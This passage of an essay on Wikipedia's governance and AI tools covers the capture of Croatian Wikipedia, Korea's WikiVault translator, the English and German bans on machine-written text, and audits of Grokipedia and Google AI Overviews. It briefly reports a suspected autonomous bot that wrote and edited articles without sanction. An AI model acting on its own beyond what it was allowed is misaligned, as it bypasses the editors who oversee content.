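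Another reply is that a powerful core can still work well with everyone else. Bayer and Mitchsavl's *To wiki, perchance to groki* summarizes a 2025 study of the English, Spanish and Italian Wikipedias by Pilati, Sacco and Artime. The study confirmed that a small group makes the vast majority of edits, but found that its members work closely with one another and that occasional contributors step in on particular articles. This answers the complaint that a few people write Wikipedia alone, though it doesn't show whether those people would give up power if the others wanted them to.

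### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right history. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on the Jasenovac concentration camp called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' figures. The camp belonged to the Ustase, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political dissidents.

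Serbian Wikipedia had a similar language and history, ran on the same software and was just as tempting to nationalists, yet no group managed to take it over. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people to find out why, including editors from both editions and volunteers who work across many languages.

One difference was how the two editions chose their leaders. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia said he made anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and after two months gave them the power to appoint others. On the Croatian edition, one man was for a time practically the only active person with that power. A second leader coordinated with allies on Discord and Telegram and installed friends as administrators. He also installed two checkusers, volunteers who can see the technical data behind an account, such as its IP address, and one of them later fabricated some of that data.

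The Serbian edition also had proper rules. Editors needed an account that had been active for three months to vote in administrator elections, which made it harder to win with fake accounts, a tactic the Croatian group often used. As late as June 2021, the Croatian edition's page on administrators described no way to remove one. The Croatian edition also had no written policy on blocking, and one administrator cited the rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias.

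Serbian Wikipedia had more active editors, an average of 318 a month since 2016 compared with 181, but interviewees put more weight on the mix of political views. One said the Serbian community was split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, so neither side could take over. This fits what Shi and colleagues found on English Wikipedia.

The case weakens the argument for collective editing because the group used Wikipedia's own procedures against its critics. In a 2021 report, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, concluded that the group had exploited "a weakness in Wikipedia's model of community self-governance". Kharazian and colleagues point to similar complaints about the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions.

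Defenders of collective editing reply that volunteers did most of the work of ending the capture of Croatian Wikipedia. By 2020 they had helped remove many of the administrators, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. The new administrators added basic rules on administrators' conduct, and one editor said that he could now write about minority languages in Croatia, which had been impossible before. The Serbian edition shows that the same model can resist capture. But ending the capture in Croatia took most of a decade, and during that time students were reading a sanitized account of a death camp.

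Kharazian and colleagues compared only two editions and relied on what people remembered years later, and the Croatian editors they quote are all critics of the old group. Serbian Wikipedia also had biases. An early version of its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which the Bosnian Serb army killed Bosniaks, played down the killings.

### Sanger's nine theses

Sanger published nine theses on reforming Wikipedia in September 2025, about a month before Grokipedia opened. He wants Wikipedia to reveal who its most powerful editors are and to abolish what he calls source blacklists, the public lists of outlets that editors have agreed not to rely on. He also proposes allowing competing articles on the same subject, ending most indefinite blocks and creating a legislature to make the rules.

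Defenders of collective editing answer concerns about anonymity by arguing that anyone can look up an editor's edits and arguments without knowing her name. Naming people who write about nationalism or war would also expose them to harassment. Kharazian and colleagues took this risk seriously enough to publish their interviewees' details only in aggregate. The risk seems a good reason to keep ordinary editors anonymous, but a less convincing one for the few people who can block others or see their IP addresses. An untrustworthy person can abuse those powers, as the fabricated data in Croatia shows. Still, the interviewees blamed what happened there on a lack of rules and outside scrutiny, and disclosing names would not have provided a way to remove an administrator.

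Defenders of the blacklists reply that an encyclopedia has to judge its sources. It must give a historian of Jasenovac more weight than a denier, and Croatian Wikipedia went wrong partly by treating them as equals. Wikipedia's editors make these judgements in public and can reverse them. Sanger's complaint is about who does the judging. If the people who discuss sources lean one way, the list will probably lean with them, so the strength of the reply depends on the mix of people in the discussion. Researchers have tried to measure whether Wikipedia's articles lean too, which is a separate question.

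If Shi and colleagues are right about why mixed groups do well, competing articles would be the most damaging change. They argue that because Wikipedia has only one article on each topic, anyone who wants to influence it has to work with people who disagree. If each side had its own version, the sides could stop talking. Something like this happened in the former Yugoslavia, where Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions split from a shared Serbo-Croatian one in 2002 and 2003. The Wikimedia Foundation's report partly attributes the capture to the split. The shared edition survived with few active editors, and one Serbian editor described it as a place for "outcasts".

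The Croatian case supports Sanger on blocking and rule-making, though. Administrators there blocked their critics freely because no written policy stopped them. English Wikipedia does have detailed rules on blocks, so there he objects to how administrators apply them. A legislature might also bring some people back to discussions of the rules, but more than 0.8 percent of editors would need to take an interest.

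### What depends on having enough editors

Some of Wikipedia's strengths come from its procedures and would survive with very few editors. A public history lets anyone see how an article changed, and old versions of the Jasenovac article stayed on record while the administrators who wanted them were in charge. The citation rule gives any reader grounds to remove a claim, and one person can revert an edit in a few seconds. Any publisher could copy these features. For example, xAI could add a complete revision history to Grokipedia without recruiting volunteers.

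Whether errors and bias get corrected depends on who takes part. During ClueBot NG's outages, people caught the vandalism because enough of them were watching. An editor interviewed by Kharazian and colleagues, who had led an effort to remove climate-change denial from many editions, said that Wikipedia's defenses against disinformation are very good but need a lot of editors, which small editions and obscure English articles often lack. Having many editors is not enough, since a like-minded group can defend its own mistakes for years.

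Rules that limit administrators are harder to classify. They protect a community only if its members write them before someone wants to break them and other people enforce them afterwards. Serbian Wikipedia opened up its leadership early, while it was small and nobody had much to gain by capturing it. English Wikipedia's editors wrote most of its rules while it was growing fast, and would probably find it much harder to write them today.

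## The case for AI tools under community rules

Korean Wikipedia has never had enough editors. A veteran editor whom Song and colleagues interviewed estimated that it has about a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia and 2.5 percent as many active contributors. Korean sources are scarce on many subjects, so much of the work is translating English articles, which is slow.

Some people think a volunteer encyclopedia community should use a language model but stay in charge of it. The model may draft, translate or look for errors, but a volunteer decides whether to publish the result, and the community can restrict the tool or switch it off.

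### The Foundation's strategy

The Wikimedia Foundation adopted a version of this view in April 2025. In *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia's humans first*, Albon and Zia wrote "We're not" in answer to people who had asked when the Foundation would replace its human-curated knowledge with AI. The Foundation would instead use AI to remove technical barriers for volunteers and help them with routine work, such as translation and patrolling for bad edits.

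The Wikimedia Foundation considered two alternatives to its strategy of using AI to support editors, according to Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors*. One was to go on using AI only here and there. The Foundation feared this would make Wikipedia less relevant and leave editors overloaded, because anyone can now produce convincing text. The other was to invest in generating articles, which the Foundation rejected partly because of hallucinations and bias and partly because it might discourage existing volunteers.

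The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate and onboard newcomers* quotes the Foundation's argument that if it funded new content before moderation, the new content "will overwhelm the capacity of the editors" to moderate it. The Foundation added that this balance might shift with time, and it did not rule out machine-written articles permanently.

Two months later, many editors objected to the Foundation's plan for a two-week trial, on phones, of short article summaries written by a model. One called it a "ghastly idea", and the Foundation paused the trial within days. The objections were partly about hallucinations. The Foundation had also misjudged its authority, since it runs the servers while volunteers decide what the articles contain.

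### How WikiVault works

In Korea the idea came from editors. By late 2024 some of them were discussing AI editing bots on the Village Pump, the edition's main discussion page, where the cost of using a model kept coming up. Wikimedia Korea, the local association, offered money and testing through an existing program for volunteer projects. A longtime editor then built WikiVault, which was released in April 2025.

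To translate, an editor picks an English article, or part of one, and can add instructions. The program first tidies the markup (the code behind links, footnotes and information boxes) and looks up the Korean equivalents of the links and boxes. A model then translates the text into the plain register that Korean Wikipedia uses, and the program repairs any markup that is still broken. The editor sees the English and Korean side by side, corrects the Korean and publishes it directly.

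WikiVault can also draft an article on a subject that English Wikipedia lacks. The editor describes the topic, the program searches Google, and a model writes a short draft with citations. Editors rarely use this feature; since July 2025, 99.3 percent of the articles they created with the tool have been translations. One administrator drafted an article on gochujang-jjigae, a chili-paste stew, and found that it relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia does not accept as sources. The draft gave the article a structure, but the administrator had to redo the sourcing from scratch.

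The tool came with a few safeguards. Editors have to turn it on in their preferences, a step its makers added to keep people from flooding the site with articles. Users see a notice that they must review the translation. At Wikimedia Korea's request, the tool also adds a "wikivault" tag to each edit in the public revision history. Editors can get around the tag, but most uses of the tool are publicly visible.

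The makers did not tell the wider community about the tool until it was ready. One person involved expected an early announcement to start an exhausting argument about AI in general, and preferred to release the tool and withdraw it if people disliked it. Waiting broke no rule, because Korean Wikipedia does not require approval for such gadgets, but it is slightly at odds with the claim that the community decides.

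### What 55 editors did with it

Song and colleagues interviewed ten of the tool's users and analyzed Korean Wikipedia's edit records from July 2024 to 23 February 2026. Researchers usually have to guess which text came from a model, but here they could identify it by the tag.

Only 55 editors used WikiVault in the first ten months, in a community where about 49,000 people made at least one edit. They created 7,607 articles (about 138 each), or 11.1 percent of all new ones, and added 27.0 percent of all new text. Nearly 80 percent of them had made more than 1,000 edits before trying the tool, so WikiVault mostly increased the output of people who already knew the rules. It also helped a few others. One newcomer thought he might have dropped out if he had needed to learn the markup first, and another user translated an article after meaning to do it for two decades.

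To see what happened to the articles afterwards, Song and colleagues compared them with similar articles that nobody had edited with WikiVault. For existing articles they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. They paired 1,767 articles with others created in the same month that had similar length, readership and editing over the previous four weeks. Four weeks after the WikiVault edit, the articles were 2.6 times as long as their pairs and had about twice as many readers, although the plausible range for readership was 1.06 to 3.77 times.

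New articles have no earlier period for comparison, so Song and colleagues matched 4,360 WikiVault articles with others from the same week and broad topic that also had an English counterpart. The WikiVault articles were 68 percent longer than their matches at first and 65 percent longer after twelve weeks. They drew about 30 percent more readers in the first two weeks but about half as many by the twelfth week.

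These are measures of length and attention. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested whether the translations were accurate. Some of the gain in readers may also come from editors choosing subjects that were about to be in the news, and matching on past readership cannot correct for that. The study is not fully independent. One interviewee later joined the research team, though they did not code their own interview, and one author has the same username that Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) gives for the tool's inventor. Song and colleagues also did not interview anyone who had avoided the tool.

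### The backlog

WikiVault made translation much faster but did little to speed up checking. Editors disagreed about how much checking a translation needed. One compared the English original with both WikiVault's version and Google Translate's. Another usually published the output at once and added it to a personal list to review later.

The edit records are consistent with this. In the week of its creation, a WikiVault article was 13.6 percentage points more likely to lose some text than the article it was paired with, which may often have been the translator tidying up. The next week, people were slightly less likely to edit it than its pair, and after that the two differed little. Song and colleagues quote an administrator who counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations.

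Editors first set up a separate category for unreviewed WikiVault articles and a team to go through it, but the backlog persisted. An editor who liked the tool then proposed a daily limit on translations, partly because they feared that somebody would otherwise propose banning AI altogether. The limit was easy to program, but editors treated it as a question for the community and debated it on the Village Pump. The limit took effect on 23 February 2026, the day the study's data end, so the data cannot show whether it worked.

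### Borrowed judgment

Editors who translate an English article also bring over English Wikipedia's decisions about what to include and how to describe it. For example, English editors accept describing an athlete as "one of the world's best" if there is a source, but one administrator said this breaks the Korean edition's neutrality rule. English articles also use Russian-derived spellings for some Uzbek names. Another editor thought the English article on Malaysia was well written but was not what Korean readers needed to know.

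Skilled translators can fix such things, but the administrator worried that more editors now treat the English edition's style and layout as correct. Editors also trust its sources. One user said that working with WikiVault begins with assuming that the English article's references are sound, because Korean libraries often lack them: "Ultimately, you have to trust it." This assumption is risky because many of English Wikipedia's citations failed FutureHouse's test on gene articles, and a faithful translation copies the bad citations too.

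Some Korean editors worried that their edition would become a mirror of the English one, and the community organized an event for writing about local subjects. One editor traveled to the towns of Gongju and Buyeo to collect photographs and material. According to one administrator, articles that seek "Featured" status, the highest grade, increasingly need something that only Korean Wikipedia has. During the study, editors kept producing articles without an English counterpart at about the same rate. But only 55 people were using the tool, and the result might be different with 500.

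### What the English and German editions forbid

The two largest communities to have voted on the question in 2026 chose much stricter rules.

English Wikipedia restricted machine-written text in steps. In August 2025 its editors allowed administrators to delete some machine-written pages without discussion. In October they adopted a one-line guideline against using models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a broad ban, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, most of them in favor. Under the guideline on writing articles with large language models, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with exceptions for translation and for correcting one's own prose. The first wording let editors use a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. A week later "refinements" had been changed to "basic copyedits", according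 to the text reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The ban was still in force on 22 October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

Ellia Lebleu, the editor who proposed the ban, partly had in mind software that edits on its own. Earlier that month, a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

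German Wikipedia had voted earlier, in a poll that closed on 15 February 2026 with 208 in favor of a ban and 108 against. Opponents had argued that such a far-reaching decision should need a two-thirds majority, which the ban would have missed by three votes.

| | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or rewriting articles | Banned | Banned |
| Correcting one's own text | Spelling, punctuation and very small changes of style, after human review | Spelling and grammar only |
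| Translating from another Wikipedia | Allowed, if the translator knows both languages and checks the text and its sources | Allowed, after a full check for accuracy |
| Research and spotting errors | Allowed, if the editor verifies the results | Allowed, if the editor verifies the results |
| Comments in discussions | Strongly discouraged, and others may hide them | Banned |
| Deletion on sight | Pages with clear signs that nobody reviewed the model's text | The same, and articles with implausible, invented or misattributed references |
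| Blocking an editor | Needs more evidence than writing style | Permanent for repeat offenders, but only on very clear evidence |

The German rules also bar tools that make edits without a person reviewing each one, and forbid citing outside texts that a model recognizably wrote, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The citation ban could be hard to apply. Many reputable scientific journals now let authors use models if they disclose it, according to heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*.

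English Wikipedia allows deletion on sight only in narrow cases, such as when a chatbot's reply to its user is left in the text ("Here is your Wikipedia article on..."). A high score from a detection program is not enough. Most machine-written articles go through the slower ordinary deletion process. But according to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, as it stood in June 2026, reviewers can remove text without finding a specific error if it is reasonably certain that a model wrote it, and whoever wants it back has to show that it complies with the rules.

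Supporters of the German ban thought "by humans, for humans" could become a mark of quality. Opponents replied that readers should care about the result rather than how an editor produced it, and that nobody can reliably tell who used a model. One wrote, "Well-intentioned, but without detection methods and procedures, it's not enforceable."

Both communities still made an exception for translation, which is what Koreans use WikiVault for. The English conditions are stricter than Korean practice. The May 2026 version of Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires translators to check the original article's sources before publishing. Trusting the references without checking them, or publishing first and reviewing later, would break the guideline. Editors may keep raw output in their own workspace only if they tag it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

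### Who does the reviewing

Critics of this middle course argue that it saves effort on writing, the part of the job that volunteers enjoyed, when Wikipedia is short of people to check what others have written. Models make this shortage worse because they can produce a paragraph in seconds, but checking it still takes as long as reading the sources.

Machine-written text can take more work to check than to produce. Wikipedia's article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once contained a machine-written passage with German and French citations, according to the Taiwanese report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026). Someone had to open both cited documents to discover that, although they were real, neither was relevant and the French one was about a different creature.

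Paid translation produced the same problem on a larger scale. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays contractors to translate articles into other languages with chatbots, and has published more than 1,500. A job posting offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, though its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, says there is no fixed quota. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Lebleu spot-checked the first few translations on a list and found that some had swapped sources or added sentences without sources. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to the text.

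One reply is to set a daily limit on AI-written text, as the Korean editors did. The limit only covers text that passes through a tool the community controls, so a translation pasted in from ChatGPT doesn't count towards it.

It may work better to make the person who publishes the text take on more of the burden of checking it. English Wikipedia did not ban the association's translators, but it blocks any translator who commits another offense after four valid warnings within six months for text that its sources do not support. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. A reviewer therefore only has to find a handful of errors, not all of them. Some good translations will probably be lost.

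This approach depends on knowing who used a model. Song and colleagues point out that ordinary chatbot use usually leaves no trace in the revision history, whereas the Koreans could see from WikiVault's tag how big their backlog was. A strict ban may hide the problem, since editors who could be blocked for admitting they used a model have a good reason to keep quiet.

Models can also do some of the reviewing. The association now has translators run each draft through a second model that compares it with the original. 404 Media doubts this will help much, and reports that a private school found a failure rate of at least 10 percent in its own tests when it used AI to check AI-written questions. A volunteer has built a tool that checks whether citations support their claims, though Lebleu says it makes mistakes too. But a checker can save work without always being right, as long as a person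 makes the final decision. ClueBot NG misses plenty of vandalism, but Wikipedia coped much worse without it. The English and German communities have both banned machine writing, but their rules allow models to help with reviewing, which is the work in shortest supply.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, drew a similar line in June 2026. He told the news agency AFP that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem is still "very, very bad", and that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). If errors keep falling, this argument against direct AI editing will weaken, and the Foundation has already allowed for that possibility.

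Small Wikipedia editions have the most to gain from AI tools but the fewest people to check the results. An editor of the Kannada Wikipedia, written in a language of southern India, told the community that AI-assisted writing was a "game changer" even though fact-checking was slow. The Greenlandic edition, however, closed after it filled with faulty machine translations.

Song and colleagues raise a harder problem. Good reviewers of translations mostly learned the rules by translating and writing themselves, so a tool that does this work for newcomers may leave the community with fewer people able to judge its output. Korean Wikipedia's veterans are in their thirties and forties and have less time than they used to. One still translates by hand because they enjoy thinking about the context, but uses WikiVault when tired.

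## Are machine-written articles accurate and well sourced?

Findings about the accuracy of machine-written articles often seem to conflict because researchers have tested different things. They can check whether a sentence is true, whether its cited source exists, whether that source supports the sentence, and what kind of source it is. A sentence can pass some of these tests and fail others. If DiResta is right, the sentence about the 22 million tweets is false, but its source exists and supports it. The line about Feist's father cited a real article that didn't mention him. Many true sentences have no footnote.

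Accuracy matters most and is the hardest quality to test, because the checker has to know the right answer. The journal Nature set the model in 2005, when it asked experts to look for errors in paired Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica articles on scientific subjects, without telling them which encyclopedia each article came from. Most research on Grokipedia examines its sources instead, because a program can count millions of them.

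### What Grokipedia cites

The largest study, *What did Elon change?* by Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, compares their copy of the launch edition with Wikipedia. Triedman also works part-time for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm but did this research independently.

Researchers first measured how much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. A program cut every article into short overlapping passages, turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched it with the most similar passage in the other encyclopedia. A score of 1 means the two passages are as close as the method can measure. Entries that credit Wikipedia averaged 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some uncredited entries are also copies. The entry on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station opens with the same sentences as Wikipedia's, including the error "Commissioned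 on 1996". So at launch, Grokipedia took many of its facts and some of its mistakes from Wikipedia.

To judge the sources, Triedman and Mantzarlis used a list of 880 websites whose reliability Wikipedia's editors have often discussed.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
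| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Among the Grokipedia entries that don't credit Wikipedia, 11.7 percent cite a blacklisted site, compared with 0.9 percent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Some of that gap comes from length, since a longer article has more chances to cite a blacklisted site. The worst sources also make up a tiny share of all citations. Grokipedia had 42 citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site Infowars, while Wikipedia had none to either.

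Sanger would object that this list is one of the things he wants Wikipedia to abolish, so Grokipedia was bound to do badly on it. Triedman and Mantzarlis partly answer this by repeating the comparison with scores that outside researchers had built from several sets of news ratings. Sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 made up 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's, a smaller gap than on the list but in the same direction. Neither the list nor the scores cover most of the sites the two encyclopedias cite.

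Grokipedia also cites Grok's own output. The launch edition had 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that X users had shared. A sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites a conversation in which the user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. By September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues had found 269 citations to Grokipedia itself, spread over 29 of the 1,000 articles they examined. These citations don't give readers a source outside the system to check against, as even a weak newspaper story would.

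Mehdizadeh and colleagues chose the articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised most often and paired each with the Grokipedia article of the same title. They found 34.0 citations per 1,000 words on Wikipedia and 21.8 on Grokipedia. Mohammadi and Yasseri had also found fewer references per word in Grokipedia's rewritten entries.

Grokipedia's articles gain about 21 citations for each extra 1,000 words, almost regardless of the subject, while Wikipedia's citation density varies about three times as much. Mehdizadeh and colleagues think this is consistent with a mechanical quota, though they cannot see Grokipedia's instructions. A quota would be a poor way to source an encyclopedia, because a disputed claim about a living politician needs more support than a summary of a film's plot.

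They also had a language model sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories. To check that the results didn't depend on their choice of articles, they repeated the work on 200 subjects from Vital Articles, a list of core topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain.

| Share of citations | Wikipedia, most revised | Grokipedia, most revised | Wikipedia, vital | Grokipedia, vital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
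| Academic and scholarly | 26.7% | 9.9% | 61.8% | 35.8% |
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Government and official | 8.2% | 12.4% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Corporate and commercial | 7.1% | 12.2% | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% | 10.4% | 15.6% |
| NGOs and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 11.7% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
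| User-generated content | 1.4% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

These categories describe where a source comes from, not whether it is accurate. The sorting is also less certain than the decimal places in the results suggest. A second model agreed with the first on 81.8 percent of a sample of 400 citations. Two people then sorted 150 of the citations on which the models agreed and 50 on which they disagreed. The people agreed with each other on 90 percent of the first group but only 30 percent of the second. On the 15 citations in the second group where the people agreed, the first model matched them three times.

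Most of the difficulty in classifying sources comes from borderline cases, such as telling a think tank's article from an opinion piece, so the small difference in opinion sources probably means little. The academic category was easier to apply, and Wikipedia's lead in academic sources looks too big to be a classification error.

### Why two studies disagree about academic sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites and only two, JSTOR and ResearchGate, among Wikipedia's.

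The main reason is probably that they classified websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the works cited. Wikipedia's article on Stalin, for example, cites a scholarly biography by Oleg Khlevniuk through a scan on the Internet Archive. This citation counts as an academic source when sorted by work but as an online portal when sorted by website. About a tenth of the Wikipedia citations in the later study link to books on the Internet Archive or Google Books. A printed book cited without a link can't appear in a ranking of websites.

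A list of the top 100 sites also leaves out most of the evidence, since those sites account for only 30.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 25.2 percent of Grokipedia's. Counting 19 sites also doesn't measure how often articles cite them.

The samples also differ. Triedman and Mantzarlis used nearly the whole launch edition, including articles on obscure villages and minor athletes, while Wikipedia's volunteers have worked for years on the 1,000 most-revised articles. The academic share depends heavily on the subjects chosen. On Grokipedia it is 9.9 percent for the most-revised articles and 35.8 percent for the vital ones, though Wikipedia's share is much higher in both groups. Nobody has yet sorted the citations in obscure articles by the work cited, and Grokipedia might do better there.

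The date of the copy seems to matter least. Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared November 2025 and September 2026 copies of 69 Grokipedia articles, and the academic share of the articles' citations rose only from 9.9 to 10.4 percent.

Sampling probably also explains the disagreement about the number of citations. Across the whole launch edition, Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as the matching Wikipedia articles, but among the most-revised articles, which have the most Wikipedia editors, it has about a quarter fewer. A typical Wikipedia article is short and has few footnotes, so a machine can easily include more.

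### Whether the sources support the text

None of this shows whether the cited pages support the claims Grokipedia cites them for. Triedman and Mantzarlis left that question to later research, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues did not systematically check whether the cited works exist.

The best evidence is a handful of checks by PolitiFact. Tuquero found that Grokipedia's article on "Monday" was a 96 percent match with Wikipedia's but omitted all 22 of Wikipedia's references. Its article on the "culminating point", an idea from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, copied Wikipedia's text but cited the wrong chapter of his book. Even if both articles are accurate, readers would have trouble confirming them.

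A reporter looking for faults will pick striking cases, so these examples don't give an error rate. Checkers also make mistakes. PolitiFact listed a Grokipedia statement about the order of the Nobel ceremony as an error, then removed the item in December 2025 because Grokipedia had been right. Nature's experts could have made mistakes too, but their mistakes were less likely to favor one encyclopedia because they didn't know which one they were reading.

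### Whether the articles are true

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tried to measure accuracy automatically. For the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia, a small language model extracted up to ten factual claims from the Grokipedia version and compared each with the Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported 79.1 percent of the claims, contradicted 1.8 percent and did not settle the other 19.1 percent. In a second check, pages from 133 selected websites, such as those of governments, academic publishers and news agencies, supported 73.4 percent and contradicted 1.7 percent.

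The low rate of contradiction counts in Grokipedia's favor, but at that rate an article with 400 claims would still have about seven false ones. The true rate may be lower, because the model labeled claims false too often. When a person rechecked 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, only 24 claims looked false, compared with the model's 33.

The error rate may also be higher. Checking against Wikipedia cannot reveal errors that Grokipedia copied from it, and nobody knows how many of the unsettled claims are true. Those claims matter most to the argument for machine writing because they are where Grokipedia goes beyond Wikipedia. They could be inventions or valuable details that volunteers never found.

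Saeed and Razniewski also generated their own encyclopedia by having models write from memory. On the same 1,000 subjects, Wikipedia supported 86.0 percent of the generated encyclopedia's claims and contradicted 0.8 percent. They present this as evidence that staying close to Wikipedia's wording does not make an article more accurate. Length may be part of the explanation, though, because their articles averaged about 2,000 words and Grokipedia's about 7,400, and a shorter article can stick to well-known facts.

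A person who knows the subject can check claims that a program can't. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found 32 errors in the 5,600-word Grokipedia article about himself. The 700-word Wikipedia article about him had none. At Grokipedia's rate, an article that long would have about four.

Grok seemed to have invented only seven of the 32 errors, including an award from Manhattan College. Removing every hallucination would therefore have left most of the mistakes in this article. A separate entry titled "Bill Adair" merges him with a baseball player and manager who died in 2002, so it describes him hitting 20 home runs in a season and later winning a Pulitzer Prize. Checking the footnotes one at a time might not catch this kind of error, since a source can be accurate about one of the two men.

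The article is also poorly written, explaining PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Adair would give it a D if a student handed it in, while Sanger gave his own entry a C.

Even so, he thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from it. Their article on him dwells on trivial events, underplays bigger ones and includes no criticism of his work. Grok found details in obscure online sources and added context, and he says it can bring balance to articles that lack it. Sanger also thinks Grokipedia offers a richer account. Both men were reading about themselves and knew which encyclopedia they were reading, so their grades are weak evidence about millions of other articles. The errors they identified are much stronger evidence, because few people are better placed to recognize them.

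### Answers above the search results

Researchers have tested Google's AI Overviews more thoroughly than Grokipedia. The largest recent audit is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), who entered 55,393 trending searches into Google from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. About half of the searches were on sports. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

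It found that 11.0 percent of the claims lacked proper support. None of the cited pages mentioned 7.0 percent of all the claims, and a cited page contradicted another 2.7 percent. One of the contradicted claims was that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, when the source described a loop around it. The sources disagreed with one another about the remaining 1.4 percent. When two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

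Part of the 11 percent failure rate comes from the method. The program did not read social media pages or videos, and about 60 percent of the failures were in overviews that cited at least one. If those pages supported every such claim, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also failed often, because the cited pages had changed by the time the program read them. But the first step missed about one fact in six, so nobody checked those. Invented links seem rare, since the program failed to capture text from fewer than 1 percent of the cited pages it tried to collect.

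Two other audits found much less support.

| | Searches | Text used for checking | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, spring 2026 | All pages the overview cites | 89.0% |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions, early 2026 | Only the passages that the links point to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Pages cited for that statement | 56.7% |

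Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran its test for the New York Times. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used an Oumi model as the checker on 3,611 questions from a medical benchmark. The model was stricter than human checkers, so they raised its figure from 47.1 to 56.7 percent, with a plausible range of 45 to 69 percent.

The results differ partly because the studies used different questions and different rules for what counts as support. A claim passes more easily if any page cited in the overview can support it than if the support has to be in one highlighted passage. Xu and colleagues found 94.8 percent support on health topics, but they had only 74 health overviews, which answered whatever people happened to be searching for that spring. The medical benchmark has long, detailed questions, and support was somewhat lower for the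 more complex ones. Google's citations are probably more reliable for a question about who won last night's game than for a list of symptoms.

In Oumi's test, 91 percent of Google's AI Overviews contained the right answer, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported by their sources. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that the linked sources could not confirm rose from 37 to 56 percent. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the official answers were wrong. The second objection matters less, since Gemini models score within about 3 points of each other on the original questions and on Google's corrected set.

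To measure correctness, Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade the overviews against checklists that doctors had written for each question. The checklists give points for what a good answer includes and subtract points for harmful or false statements. The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the points for accuracy, and most of the lost points were for omissions. On 2,065 questions, the doctors had named at least one specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews made such a claim.

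These scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether the citations supported the text, and health overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with them. The model may write mostly from what it learned in training and find matching links afterwards, though the study cannot confirm this. Most of the large studies of Grokipedia have looked only at its sources, so they may not show how accurate its articles are.

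The audits also differ on how good the overviews' sources are. Xu and colleagues found the sources more credible on average than the whole first page of search results but slightly less credible than the top three. Agnoli and colleagues found that health overviews relied more on commercial sites such as WebMD, and less on universities and governments, than the top five results did. The differences in quality were small.

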